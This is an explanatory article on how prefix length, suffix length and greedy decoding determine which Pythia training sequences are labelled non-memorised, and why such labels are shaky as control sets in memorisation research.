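# How extraction thresholds decide which Pythia sequences count as non-memorised

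## What does it mean to call a training sequence non-memorised?

A language model has memorised a passage of its training text when it has stored information about that particular passage, often to the point of repeating it word for word. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the passage's opening words, and they call the passage non-memorised if the model does not reproduce what follows. The result depends on how much of the opening the model receives, how much it must then produce, and how it chooses its words.

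### Tokens, probabilities and the Pythia models

A language model handles text as tokens, units that are often a whole word or a fragment of one. Fifty tokens come to about 25 English words, by the count that Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give for one large training set. For any run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer continuation y, given a prompt p, is the product of the single steps:

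q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × q(y₃ | p, y₁, y₂) × …

A decoding rule turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so a prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the output can differ between runs.

Much of the work on memorisation uses the Pythia models, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for research on training (*Pythia*, 2023). They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team trained each size twice, once on a public text collection called the Pile and once on a copy of it with near-duplicate documents removed. *The Pile* (2021) describes 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. All models trained on the same version of the Pile received the same data in the same order, and the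 team published 154 saved states of every model along with a script that rebuilds each training batch. Anyone can therefore look up whether and when a model was trained on a given passage. The lookup has to use the batches rather than the Pile itself because the full Pile holds 334 billion tokens and training stopped at about 300 billion, so the standard models may never have been trained on some of it.

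Few other models allow this kind of check. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), which classifies memorised sequences by their attention patterns, says it used only Pythia models because it needed complete training data. A survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), found that researchers in the field most often study Pythia and the older GPT-Neo family, which was also trained on the Pile. Pythia is small and old by the standards of 2026, but new memorisation papers still use it.

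### The extraction test

The usual test is based on a definition by Carlini and colleagues. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, decoding greedily, outputs s when prompted with a k-token prefix that precedes s in the training data. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

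A sequence can count as non-memorised even when the model reproduces most of it correctly. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023), the source of the published Pythia labels, illustrates this with an invented patient record. The true text after "The patient name is" runs "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States", and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom". Counting the full stop, seven of the ten tokens are right and in the right place. The record still counts as non-memorised, as does an invented sentence about pi on which the model gets no tokens right. For the published labels, the prefix and the suffix (the part the model must reproduce) are 32 tokens each.

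### Why researchers compare two groups

Interpretability researchers want to know where a model stores memorised text and how it retrieves that text. They cannot tell whether a value measured on memorised sequences is unusually high without a comparison, so they take the same measurement on a control set of non-memorised sequences and interpret the difference as a sign of memorisation.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) compares 20,000 sequences from the public list of memorised sequences for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with 20,000 controls whose greedy continuation did not match the training text. Attention heads, the components that set how much weight each earlier token gets in a prediction, put over 95% of their weight on a single position 1.4 times as often on the memorised sequences as on the controls. The model's predictions were also much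 more confident on the memorised sequences, where the top token's raw score exceeded the runner-up's by 8.79 on average, compared with 2.01 on the controls.

Other groups compare gradients, which describe how changing the model's parameters would alter its error on a sequence. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a sequence's gradient aligns with the parameter update from training on that sequence. In Pythia 1B, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised sequences that occur often in the training data, around 0.25 for rare memorised ones and around 0.18 for the controls. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a small GPT-Neo model, gradients were spread differently across layers for memorised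 paragraphs, and that one attention head seemed especially involved. A third kind of comparison uses activations, the values that neurons take as the model processes text. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) reports a single neuron in Pythia 1B that separates memorised from non-memorised tokens with 99% accuracy.

Each of these results is a gap between two groups, so it depends as much on the control set as on the memorised set. Slonski warns that a random control would differ from memorised text in genre as well as in memorisation, because memorised text tends to come from speeches, licences, scripture and song lyrics. He therefore paired each memorised sample with a similar one that the model had not memorised. Predictability is harder to rule out as an explanation. A sequence that any competent model could easily continue is more likely to pass the extraction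 test, and it may also produce confident predictions and sharp attention for reasons unrelated to memory. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave predictability-matched controls to future work and call their account of the mechanism correlational.

### Never seen, not reproduced, no trace

The word "non-memorised" can be confusing because it could mean that the model never saw a passage, that the model fails to reproduce it, or that training on it had no lasting effect on the model.

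Text that was never in the training data is a non-member. Membership depends only on the data, and with Pythia one can check it without running the model. Even so, the boundary between members and non-members can be unclear. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models, collected sequences that the models completed verbatim, deleted those sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Many had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data or overlapped with shorter passages that the filter had missed, and some were simple patterns such as counting. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. This suggests that most of these completions came from text the models had in effect seen. Cooper, Swanberg and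 colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, accordingly count a sequence as a member if the data contain a close enough variant of it.

Every sequence in a Pythia control set comes from the training data, so the model was trained on it, sometimes many times. Calling the sequence non-memorised means only that the model failed to reproduce its suffix under one set of conditions.

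The third claim, that the model holds no specific trace of a passage, is about cause and effect. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, make it precise. Let Y(x; g) be the model's performance on sequence x after training on x at step g, and Y(x; ∞) the performance the same model would have had if x had never come up. Memorisation of x is the difference:

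τ = Y(x; g) − Y(x; ∞)

A sequence x then leaves no specific trace when τ = 0, meaning that the model does exactly as well on x as it would have done without training on it. The first term of τ is easy to measure, but the second can't be observed directly for a single sequence because it depends on a model trained without x, which doesn't exist. Lesci and colleagues instead estimate averages for groups of training batches. They take the change in the model's log-probability for trained text, from just before training on it to a later checkpoint, and subtract the change over the same period for held-out text.

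In Pythia, this method finds an effect for every group of batches right after the model trains on it. By the end of the first pass through the data, many of these effects are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although larger models retain more of them. Many sequences therefore probably have almost no lasting effect on the model. The method cannot identify which ones, however, because a group's average can be near zero even if a few of its sequences are strongly memorised and the rest are mostly forgotten.

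If Y is 1 when the model reproduces the suffix and 0 when it does not, the extraction test measures only the first term of the same equation. As Lesci and colleagues point out, it treats the second term as zero, which means the model would have failed without training on the passage. That is reasonable for long and intricate text but may not be for short or simple text, where a pass can reflect predictability as well as memory. The test can also miss an effect of training. Training might make a suffix a million times more probable, which is a large τ if Y is log-probability, and still leave one of its tokens as only the second most likely. The pass-or-fail version of Y would then be 0, the same as for a sequence on which training had no effect.

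### Why a pass tells more than a failure

Researchers treat a long exact match as evidence of memorisation because a model is unlikely to produce one by luck. To check how often a model could do so by prediction alone, Carlini and colleagues gave prompts from the Pile to GPT-2, a family of models trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences in their evaluation set, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its correct completions were mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. An exact match is therefore strong evidence on average, but weak evidence when the text is easy to predict. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) extends this criticism to all labelling by verbatim output, arguing that a model may produce a sequence because it is statistically common rather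 than because the particular prefix triggered it. Cooper and colleagues address the same concern by setting thresholds on comparable text that the model never saw.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) states that successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but that failed extraction does not imply that no memorisation took place. This is because the test tries only one prompt and one decoding rule out of very many. A longer prompt alone can change the result. In the evaluation set of Carlini and colleagues, a six-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. They also looked at sequences that occur thousands of times in the training data but that this model failed to reproduce. Many of its outputs were mostly correct and went wrong only on characters that hardly affect the meaning.

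Under greedy decoding, a single token can make a sequence count as non-memorised. For example, a model might give 31 tokens of a 32-token suffix a probability of 0.99 each, but at the remaining position give the correct token 0.45 and an incorrect one 0.50. Greedy decoding picks the incorrect token every time, so the sequence counts as non-memorised. Sampling would reproduce the whole suffix with probability 0.99³¹ × 0.45, or about one time in three.

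If passing an extraction test makes memorisation more likely, failing it must make memorisation at least slightly less likely. Cooper and colleagues write that missing their threshold is no evidence against memorisation, which is a little too strong if taken literally. How much a failure lowers the probability depends on how often the test misses memorised sequences. Their test controls only false claims of memorisation, and they say plainly that it does not measure how often this happens. Without the miss rate, a researcher cannot turn a failed extraction into a probability that the model has not memorised the text.

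### How far the label depends on the test

Studies define non-memorised sequences differently. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro include any sequence whose greedy output differs from the training text, even by one token. Stoehr and colleagues, who found the boundary of the non-memorised set "less clear" than that of the memorised one, accepted only paragraphs in which the first error came within the first 11 of 50 suffix tokens. That rule left 586 of their 13,450 paragraphs in neither group. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reserves the word "unmemorized" for sequences with no correct tokens. These definitions would classify the invented patient record differently. Its first token is wrong, which makes it a clear control by the count of tokens before the first error, but seven of its ten tokens are correct, so its score is far from zero.

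The label also depends on the model. Biderman and colleagues report that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model had memorised only 19.7% of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model memorised, so the other four-fifths are memorised for the larger model and non-memorised for the smaller one. The label can change even when the model and settings stay the same. When Eichin and colleagues re-ran the 32-token test on sequences from the published lists of memorised sequences, around 10 to 20% did not pass. They suspect that small numerical differences in hardware and software are the cause, and they question whether such a strict criterion gives a robust definition. Presumably some sequences labelled non-memorised would pass on a different machine.

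Changing the settings of an extraction test can change which sequences count as non-memorised and so belong in the control set. This matters little to a comparison with memorised sequences if few labels change, or if the relabelled sequences behave like the rest of the control set. If many labels change and the model processes those sequences much as it processes memorised text, the control set includes some of the text it is meant to exclude, and the measured gap partly reflects the test's settings as well as how the model works. The question is therefore how far the non-memorised label depends on prefix length, suffix length and decoding, and how much of a reported difference between the two groups remains when the definition changes.

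## How were the Pythia labels made?

Biderman and colleagues made the Pythia labels to study whether memorisation can be forecast. They imagined an engineer who is about to train a large model and wants to know beforehand whether it will recite some undesirable passage, such as personal data. They asked whether a smaller model, or the same model partway through training, could predict this with less compute. To find out, they tested what each Pythia model had memorised by running an extraction test on the opening of every training sequence. The engineer only needs to know that a sequence that fails this test did not leak, but researchers who use the sequence as a control also need it to be free of memorisation.

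### From training sequence to label

Pythia's developers shuffled the documents of the Pile and packed them into sequences of 2,048 tokens, and each training step used 1,024 of these sequences. Lesci and colleagues give the length as 2,049 tokens, probably because they include the token that the model has to predict at the last position. Because of the packing, a sequence can start in the middle of a document and can contain the end of one document followed by the start of another.

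The team used only the first 64 tokens of each sequence. They gave the model tokens 1 to 32 as the prefix and had it generate 32 more tokens by greedy decoding. The sequence counted as memorised if all 32 generated tokens matched tokens 33 to 64 of the training text, position by position.

In an earlier draft by Biderman and colleagues, the test covers the first 64 tokens of each document, but the published version refers to training sequences. The difference matters because a long document can fill several sequences, each with its own label. A sequence can also start partway through a document, so its prefix may begin in the middle of a sentence.

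Testing the opening of a sequence makes the prompt match the training context exactly, because the model had only tokens 1 to 32 as context when it learned to predict token 33. A prompt from further into the sequence would leave out text that the model had in training. However, packing can place the start of a new document at token 33, so that the prefix gives almost no clue to the suffix. The model will then probably fail the test, even if it could reproduce the new document from a prompt taken inside it.

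In the *Pythia* paper, Biderman and colleagues say that they set the prompt and continuation lengths to 32 tokens each "largely arbitrarily", and that trying every reasonable pair of lengths would take about as much computation as retraining all the models. They also tested only the opening of each sequence to save computation. Running text through a model takes about a third of the computation of training on it. The forecasting study covered seven checkpoints (saved states of a model during training), so running the full training data through each of them would have taken more than twice the computation of the original training run. Using only 64 of each sequence's 2,048 tokens cut this by a factor of about 32.

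### The memorisation score

Before turning the result into a label, Biderman and colleagues computed a memorisation score, which is the share of suffix positions at which the model's output has the same token as the training text. If S is the training sequence, G the greedy output, M the length of the prefix and N the length of the suffix, then:

score(M, N) = (1/N) × Σ 1(S₍M+i₎ = G₍M+i₎), summed over i = 1, …, N

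The term 1(…) equals 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ.

One of the paper's invented examples shows how strictly the score treats position. The prompt is "The case defendant is", and the true continuation is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud". The model writes "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". Counting the full stop as a token, each continuation has ten tokens:

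| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Billy | Bob | . | They | are | on | trial | for | tax | fraud |
| Model output | Billy | Bob | . | Are | they | really | on | trial | for | tax |
| Match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 3/10 = 0.3. The model produced "on trial for tax", but the extra word "really" pushed the phrase one place to the right, so none of its four words count. A measure that allowed for the shift would count seven of the ten tokens.

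A low score can therefore mean that the model has not memorised the rest of the passage, or that it generated one wrong token and then continued from it. Greedy decoding feeds each generated token back in as context, so after the first error the context no longer matches the training text. This affects the score but not whether a sequence passes. Up to the first error, the context is identical to the training text, so a sequence passes exactly when the model ranks the correct token first at every position, given the true tokens before it.

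With a 32-token suffix, the score can take 33 values, from 0/32 to 32/32. The label records only whether the score is 32/32. A sequence with 31 correct tokens (a score of about 0.97) gets the same label as one with none.

Biderman and colleagues were not sure this was the right definition. Under the heading "Are we measuring the correct thing?", they write that they adopted a definition popular in the academic literature and that it is "unclear if it is the best definition to use". They consider it well grounded in privacy concerns, where the worry is that a model will output a passage in full. They suggest the score itself may be more natural for studying how memorisation develops during training. Interpretability research seems closer to this second purpose, since a model may use much the same mechanisms to get 31 tokens right as to get 32.

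### How many sequences passed

Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on 146,432,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 299,892,736,000 tokens in total. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, memorised 1.62% of these sequences, so its memorised group contains about 2.4 million sequences and its non-memorised group about 144 million.

In a table in the draft of the forecasting study, Biderman and colleagues give 1.26% rather than 1.62% for the 12-billion-parameter model, which is less than the 1.45% they give for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The 1.26% is probably a mistake, because the overlap between the models implies a higher figure. The 12B model memorised 88.4% of the sequences that the 6.9B model memorised, and these made up 79.5% of everything the 12B model memorised. The 12B model's total must then be 0.884/0.795, or 1.11, times the 6.9B model's total, and 1.11 ×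 1.45% is 1.61%. The same calculation with each of the six smaller models gives between 1.50% and 1.58%. All of these results are much closer to 1.62% than to 1.26%.

Memorised sequences are spread evenly through the training data. In the *Pythia* paper, Biderman and colleagues had expected models to memorise more of what they saw late in training. They divided the training data into batches of 512 sequences, counted the sequences in each batch that the 12B model had memorised, and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. With 1.62% of sequences memorised, a batch would contain about 8.3 on average. The Poisson distribution fitted the counts very well, both with and without deduplication, so they concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation. Taking a whole control set from one stretch of the training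 data should therefore not by itself make the controls unusual.

The test covered only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence, leaving 1,984 tokens, or about 97%, unexamined. Each sequence contains 1,985 overlapping runs of 64 consecutive tokens, and the team tested only the first.

A sequence in the non-memorised group may therefore contain memorised text further on. As a rough estimate, if each sequence is divided into 32 blocks of 64 tokens and each block independently has a 1.62% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the 31 untested blocks would pass is 1 − 0.9838³¹, or about 40%. The true share is probably a good deal lower, because memorised passages are likely to cluster in the same documents. Biderman and colleagues gave this expected clustering as a reason to test only one passage from each document. The untested text could matter a great deal to a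 study that applies the opening's label to the whole sequence, but not to one that runs the model only on the 64 tested tokens.

### What the released files contain

EleutherAI, the research group that led the Pythia project, has made the labels public in a dataset called *pythia-memorized-evals*. *Beyond Frequency* (2025), which draws about 10,000 test sequences from it, describes each entry as a 32-token prefix followed by a 32-token continuation. The dataset lists only the sequences that passed the test, so researchers cannot use it to tell a sequence with 31 correct tokens from one with none. To find out, they would have to rerun the test using the published code and training batches.

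Researchers therefore have to build the non-memorised group themselves, usually by elimination. Eichin and colleagues took their controls from the end of the shuffled, deduplicated Pile and left out every sequence whose index was on the memorised list. They also rejected examples with heavy capitalisation, certain code characters, more than five digits or repeated substrings. This filter removes some of the text that is easiest to continue by pattern alone. It doesn't address near misses, because a sequence the model reproduces with one wrong token is left off the memorised list like any other failure.

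For *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a study of why models memorise different kinds of text, the researchers took a random 3% of the Pile and kept the first 64 tokens of each sequence. They used this sample to estimate what unmemorised text is like. A random sample includes some memorised sequences, but they have little effect on an average. If f is the memorised share, then for any property of the text:

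average over all text = f × (average over memorised text) + (1 − f) × (average over non-memorised text)

When f is below 2%, the average over non-memorised text is usually very close to the average over all text, so for most purposes the non-memorised group is ordinary Pile text. This makes it easy to sample, but random controls differ from memorised text in genre as well as in memorisation, as Slonski warned.

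Of the 32-extractable samples in the Pile, the release contains only those that open a sequence, although the same study describes it as containing all of them. A passage that starts at token 500 of a sequence could be extractable and still be missing from the list, unless a copy of it opens another sequence.

The release covers both the standard and the deduplicated models. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so Biderman and colleagues trained the deduplicated models on it for about one and a half passes to reach the same 300 billion tokens as the standard models. These models saw about 45% of the text twice, and the label does not record which sequences were repeated. They still memorised slightly less than the standard models. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the second pass may have offset some of the benefit of removing duplicates.

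The files have also changed since their first release. The latest change in the dataset's history adds a file set named "deduped.1b.new", which suggests that EleutherAI recomputed the list for the deduplicated 1-billion-parameter model. A pattern in the published results may mean that the first list had a problem. In the standard suite, the overlap figures imply that the 1.4B model memorised about 9% more sequences than the 1B model. In the deduplicated suite, the difference is only about 1%, although every other step up in size brings a clear increase. The new file may be unrelated to this pattern, but researchers who use the 1B labels should state which file they used, since a sequence could be listed as memorised in one and absent from the other.

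### One model at one checkpoint

Each model has its own list of memorised sequences, and the lists only partly overlap. Biderman and colleagues used each smaller model's list to predict the 12B model's list, and measured the precision and recall of the prediction. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorised sequences that the 12B model also memorised. Recall is the share of the 12B model's memorised sequences that the smaller model also memorised. The table shows both for the standard suite. The memorised shares for the seven smaller models come from the draft.

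| Model | Share of all sequences memorised | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.31% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 160M | 0.47% | 94.8% | 28.9% |
| 410M | 0.66% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1B | 0.85% | 93.1% | 51.2% |
| 1.4B | 0.93% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 2.8B | 1.14% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 6.9B | 1.45% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B | 1.62% | – | – |

A smaller model's success predicts a larger model's result much better than its failure does. If the 70M model reproduces a suffix, the 12B model almost always does too, with about 20,000 exceptions. But even the 6.9B model fails on about 490,000 of the 2.4 million sequences that the 12B model memorised.

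A random sequence has a 1.62% chance of being memorised by the 12B model. If the 70M model did not memorise the sequence, the chance falls only to about 1.3%, so the small model's result is almost no help in predicting the large one's. If the 6.9B model did not memorise it, the chance falls to about 0.34%. Among 20,000 random controls for the 6.9B model, the 12B model would therefore have memorised about 67, which is too few to shift most averages. The number could be much higher if the sampling favoured text that resembles memorised text.

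*Beyond Frequency* also reports that the result depends on the model. In a pilot study with 1,000 sequences, the memorisation rate was about three times as high for the 12B model as for the 70M model. A researcher who applies one model's list to another will therefore mislabel many sequences.

A sequence's label can also change as the model trains. Biderman and colleagues took the first 23 million sequences of the training data and tested the 12B model on them at seven checkpoints. Right after training on these sequences, the model could reproduce only 50.0% of those it could reproduce at the end of training. The figure rose to 64.1% after 65 million sequences, 80.9% after 105 million and 91.6% after 126 million. Some sequences also went from memorised to non-memorised. Of the sequences the model could reproduce at a given checkpoint, between 91% and 95% were still memorised at the end of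 training. For the first checkpoint, about 8% were not. The 6.9B model gave nearly the same results.

A model might become able to reproduce a sequence long after training on it because copies of the text came up again later. The deduplicated 12B model allows a partial check of this explanation. Its recall had already risen from 52.3% to 72.4% by the checkpoint at 85 million sequences, and its second pass through the data did not begin until about 100 million, so repeating the whole dataset cannot explain the rise. Shorter repeats might, since the deduplication removed near-duplicate documents but could leave the same licence text or quotation inside documents that otherwise differ. Gains in general ability might also help a model complete text that it had only partly retained.

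The draft reached the opposite conclusion about checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. Its table for the 12B model has the precision and recall columns swapped, giving the first checkpoint a recall of 91.8% and a precision of 50.0%. On that basis, Biderman and colleagues wrote that an early checkpoint could reliably show what the finished model would memorise. They corrected the table for publication and withdrew the claim. The paper's page on EleutherAI's website still has the draft's abstract, so readers may come across the old result.

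The error affects non-memorised sequences in particular. According to the draft, only 0.078% of the early sequences that the 12B model failed on at the first checkpoint were memorised by the end of training. The published version omits this figure, which does not fit the corrected recall. If half of the final memorised group was non-memorised at the first checkpoint, and that group makes up 1.62% of the data, then about 0.8% of the early failures later became passes, ten times the draft's figure. That would be roughly 190,000 of the first 23 million sequences, all eligible as controls at the first checkpoint but in the memorised group at the last.

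## How do prefix and suffix lengths move sequences across the line?

Even for one model at one checkpoint, a sequence's label depends on how many tokens the researcher supplies (the prefix) and how many the model must then reproduce (the suffix). With the prefix fixed, lengthening the suffix can change a sequence's label from memorised to non-memorised, but never the reverse. Lengthening the prefix mostly changes labels from non-memorised to memorised.

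### Longer suffixes

If the prefix stays at 32 tokens and the model decodes greedily, the first 32 tokens of a 64-token output are the same tokens the model would produce if it stopped at 32. Any sequence memorised with a 64-token suffix is therefore also memorised with a 50-token suffix, and any sequence memorised at 50 tokens is also memorised at 32. Lengthening the suffix can only add sequences to the pool of possible controls.

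Let L be a sequence's exact-match length, the number of suffix tokens that the model reproduces before its first error. The sequence counts as memorised in a test with an N-token suffix exactly when L ≥ N. For example, a sequence with L = 40 is memorised under a 32-token test but non-memorised under a 50-token test. The Pythia labels record only whether L is at least 32, so a researcher who wants to test a longer suffix has to run the model again.

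How many sequences a longer suffix relabels depends on how L varies. In the simplest model, every token has the same independent probability r of being right, and the share of sequences that pass is rᴺ. For r = 0.97:

- 32 tokens: 0.97³² ≈ 38%
- 50 tokens: 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%
- 64 tokens: 0.97⁶⁴ ≈ 14%

Moving from 32 to 50 tokens would relabel about 42% of the sequences that had passed.

If a model matches each successive token with the same probability r, a sequence that has already matched 32 tokens is no more likely to match the next 32 than any other sequence is to match its first 32. Biderman and colleagues originally assumed something like this, with r depending mainly on model size. They recognised that this would be a problem for their study, because most memorised sequences would then have only just passed. The 12B model's pass rate of 1.62% corresponds to r ≈ 0.879. At that value, only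 about 38,000 of its 2.4 million memorised sequences would still pass if they had to match 64 tokens.

### The spike at a score of 1

The 12B model's memorisation scores did not fit this assumption. Their distribution has a tall spike at 1, the score for getting all 32 tokens correct. A constant rate would also produce a spike, because the test stops at 32 tokens and gives the same score to a sequence that would match 33 tokens as to one that would match 500. With r = 0.879, about seven sequences would pass for every one whose first error came at the 32nd token. But Biderman and colleagues judged the actual spike too large for any exponential distribution. They concluded that the distribution has a thick tail, perhaps a power law, and that a typical memorised sequence continues well past 32 tokens.

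A mixture of two kinds of text would also produce a large spike. For example, if 1.67% of sequences had a per-token rate of 0.999 and the rest had a rate of 0.5, about 1.62% would pass at 32 tokens and 1.57% at 64. Almost every sequence would then be far from the line, so the choice of suffix length would hardly change which ones count as memorised.

To check whether their results depended on the threshold, Biderman and colleagues repeated their comparison of model sizes but required twice as many matching tokens. The 70M model's recall of the 12B model's memorised sequences fell from 0.197 to 0.140. They described the results as roughly the same, and the patterns in their scaling plots also persisted.

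The results of this replication are also evidence against a constant rate. At 32 tokens, the 70M model's memorised set was 20.6% of the size of the 12B model's, calculated as recall divided by precision. If each model had a constant rate, doubling the suffix to 64 tokens would square its pass rate, and the ratio would fall to 0.206², or about 4%. Recall cannot exceed this ratio, so it would have been at most 4%, but the replication found 14%.

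"Roughly the same" is a fair summary for forecasting, since small models were poor predictors at both lengths. But someone building a control set needs to know how many sequences changed label, and precision and recall give only a lower limit on that number. From 32 to 64 tokens, the 70M model's memorised set shrank by 28% relative to the 12B model's. If the prefix stayed the same, each model's 64-token set is a subset of its 32-token set. The 12B model's set therefore cannot have grown, so the 70M model must have lost at least 28% of its own. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the other models.

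| Model | Recall, 32 tokens | Recall, 64 tokens | Least share of its memorised sequences that fail at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19.7% | 14.0% | 28% |
| 160M | 28.9% | 22.2% | 23% |
| 410M | 40.1% | 33.4% | 16% |
| 1B | 51.2% | 45.1% | 11% |
| 1.4B | 55.4% | 49.7% | 10% |
| 2.8B | 65.8% | 61.1% | 6% |
| 6.9B | 79.5% | 77.5% | 1% |

The 12B model probably lost sequences too, in which case the true losses are larger. Small models seem to have more memorised sequences that end soon after the 32nd token, so suffix length matters more for them. But these sequences can make up only a small part of a random control set, because even if every sequence the 70M model had memorised failed the longer test, they would be only about 0.3% of the pool.

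### Why a longer prefix can reveal memorisation

A short prefix may fit several passages in the training data. Many software licences share sentences, so a 32-token prefix from a shared sentence does not identify the licence. Greedy decoding produces one continuation by choosing the most probable token at each step, and every passage that continues differently fails the test. A longer prefix that included the licence's name would remove the ambiguity.

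Carlini and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure happens by searching the whole training set for each prompt followed by the model's output. Among sequences that occur 100 times, 32.6% of outputs followed the same prompt somewhere in the training data, but only 15.8% matched the suffix under test. So about half of the verbatim continuations counted as failures because they came from a different passage.

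The effect of earlier text can be written as an average. Let s be the suffix, p the short prefix and c the text that might come before p:

q(s | p) = Σ w(c | p) × q(s | c, p), summed over all possible c

Here w(c | p) is the probability that c came before p. In this equation, the probability of s given the short prefix is an average over all the texts that could have come before p. The actual earlier text usually makes s more probable than this average, but it can also make s less probable. Real models follow the equation only approximately, partly because they process a prompt that begins with p as the start of a text.

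A longer prefix can make a model's prediction more reasonable but stop it from matching the training text. Suppose a programmer replaces "the Software" with "the Library" throughout a standard licence but misses one occurrence. Given a short prefix just before the missed phrase, the model produces the standard wording, which matches the text. A longer prefix includes several of the replacements, which make "the Library" more probable, so the model predicts that instead and fails the test.

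The benefit of a longer prompt also depends on the suffix. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* reports that longer prompts reveal more memorised sequences, but that the gain is smaller for four-token names than for 50-token suffixes. This is probably because a model can complete a common name such as "United States of America" without a specific prompt.

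### Extraction rates by prefix length

Carlini and colleagues found that longer prefixes reveal more memorisation, which they called the "discoverability phenomenon". They collected about 50,000 sequences at each of several lengths up to 500 tokens, choosing equal numbers from each band of duplication count. They prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and tested whether it reproduced those 50. The share of sequences it reproduced rose in proportion to the logarithm of the prompt length. For the six-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 33% at 50 tokens to 65% at 450, or about ten percentage points per doubling.

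These rates come from different sequences, since a longer prompt required a longer sequence, and long duplicated passages might have been easier to memorise. To test this, Carlini and colleagues compared sequences of 100 to 500 tokens that were duplicated equally often, and varied the prompt length within each group. At any given prompt length, the longer sequences were no easier to extract, which supports the explanation that the extra context in a longer prompt makes extraction easier.

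However, some of the gain from longer prefixes comes from better prediction. In a random sample of the Pile, the six-billion-parameter model reproduced the last 50 tokens of 7% of 1,000-token sequences. GPT-2 XL, which was not trained on the Pile, did so for 2%, and it was nearly twice as accurate with 950 tokens of context as with 50. A long prompt can show a pattern that the suffix continues, or contain the suffix's text. Some sequences therefore become extractable with a longer prefix without being more strongly memorised.

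Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested prefixes of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens on whole books. They kept the suffix at 50 tokens and counted it as extracted if a single sampled generation had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it. They started a new prefix and suffix pair every ten characters, so they tested nearly all of a book's text at every prefix length. In Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than any Pythia, the suffixes extracted with 50-token prefixes covered 14% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Longer prefixes showed that the model had memorised most of the book.

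Some passages never became extractable, including parts of a stretch of about 45,000 characters. Coverage levelled off as prefixes grew, although Cooper and colleagues expect that prefixes beyond 800 tokens would add a little more. In a novel published after the model's training, only the copyright notice was extractable, even with longer prefixes. So better prediction alone does not seem to be enough for a 50-token suffix of original prose to pass their threshold.

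In a small test in the same study, Cooper and colleagues ran Pythia 1B on 10,000 sequences of email text, with and without a single beginning-of-sequence token added before the prompt. Adding the token lowered the greedy extraction rate from 0.76% to 0.74%, a net loss of two sequences. More than two may have changed label, since gains and losses cancel out in the total.

In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tracked which individual sequences crossed the extraction threshold when other text came before the prefix. They tested three instruction-tuned models of seven or eight billion parameters, none of them Pythia, on 50,000 passages of web text from the Pile, using prefixes of 32, 64 or 128 tokens and suffixes of 32. Each prefix appeared alone, after a related document or after an unrelated one. Added text moved more suffixes below the threshold than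 above it, but some rose above it in every setting. Nearly all the suffixes that crossed were already close to the threshold, and crossings became rarer as the prefix grew.

Their threshold was much more lenient than requiring an exact greedy match. A suffix counted as extractable if its log-probability exceeded −16, a probability of about one in nine million, or an average of 0.61 per token. The models could reach that level on many suffixes through ordinary prediction. The result is therefore better evidence of how unstable labels are near a threshold than of how much these models had memorised.

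The prefix used for the published Pythia labels can't always be lengthened, because the tested suffix starts at token 33 of its training sequence and only 32 tokens come before it. If the sequence begins partway through a document, a researcher can add earlier text from that document, but the model did not have that text as context when it trained on this copy of the suffix. Starting the suffix later in the sequence also makes room for a longer prefix, but it tests different tokens.

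### 32/32, 50/50 and the position of the window

The Pythia labels use a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix. Carlini and colleagues, like many later researchers, use a 50-token suffix, often with a 50-token prefix. Carlini and colleagues chose 50 partly because it is well over the length of a typical English sentence. At their ratio of 25 words to 50 tokens, a 32-token suffix is about 16 words, or roughly one sentence.

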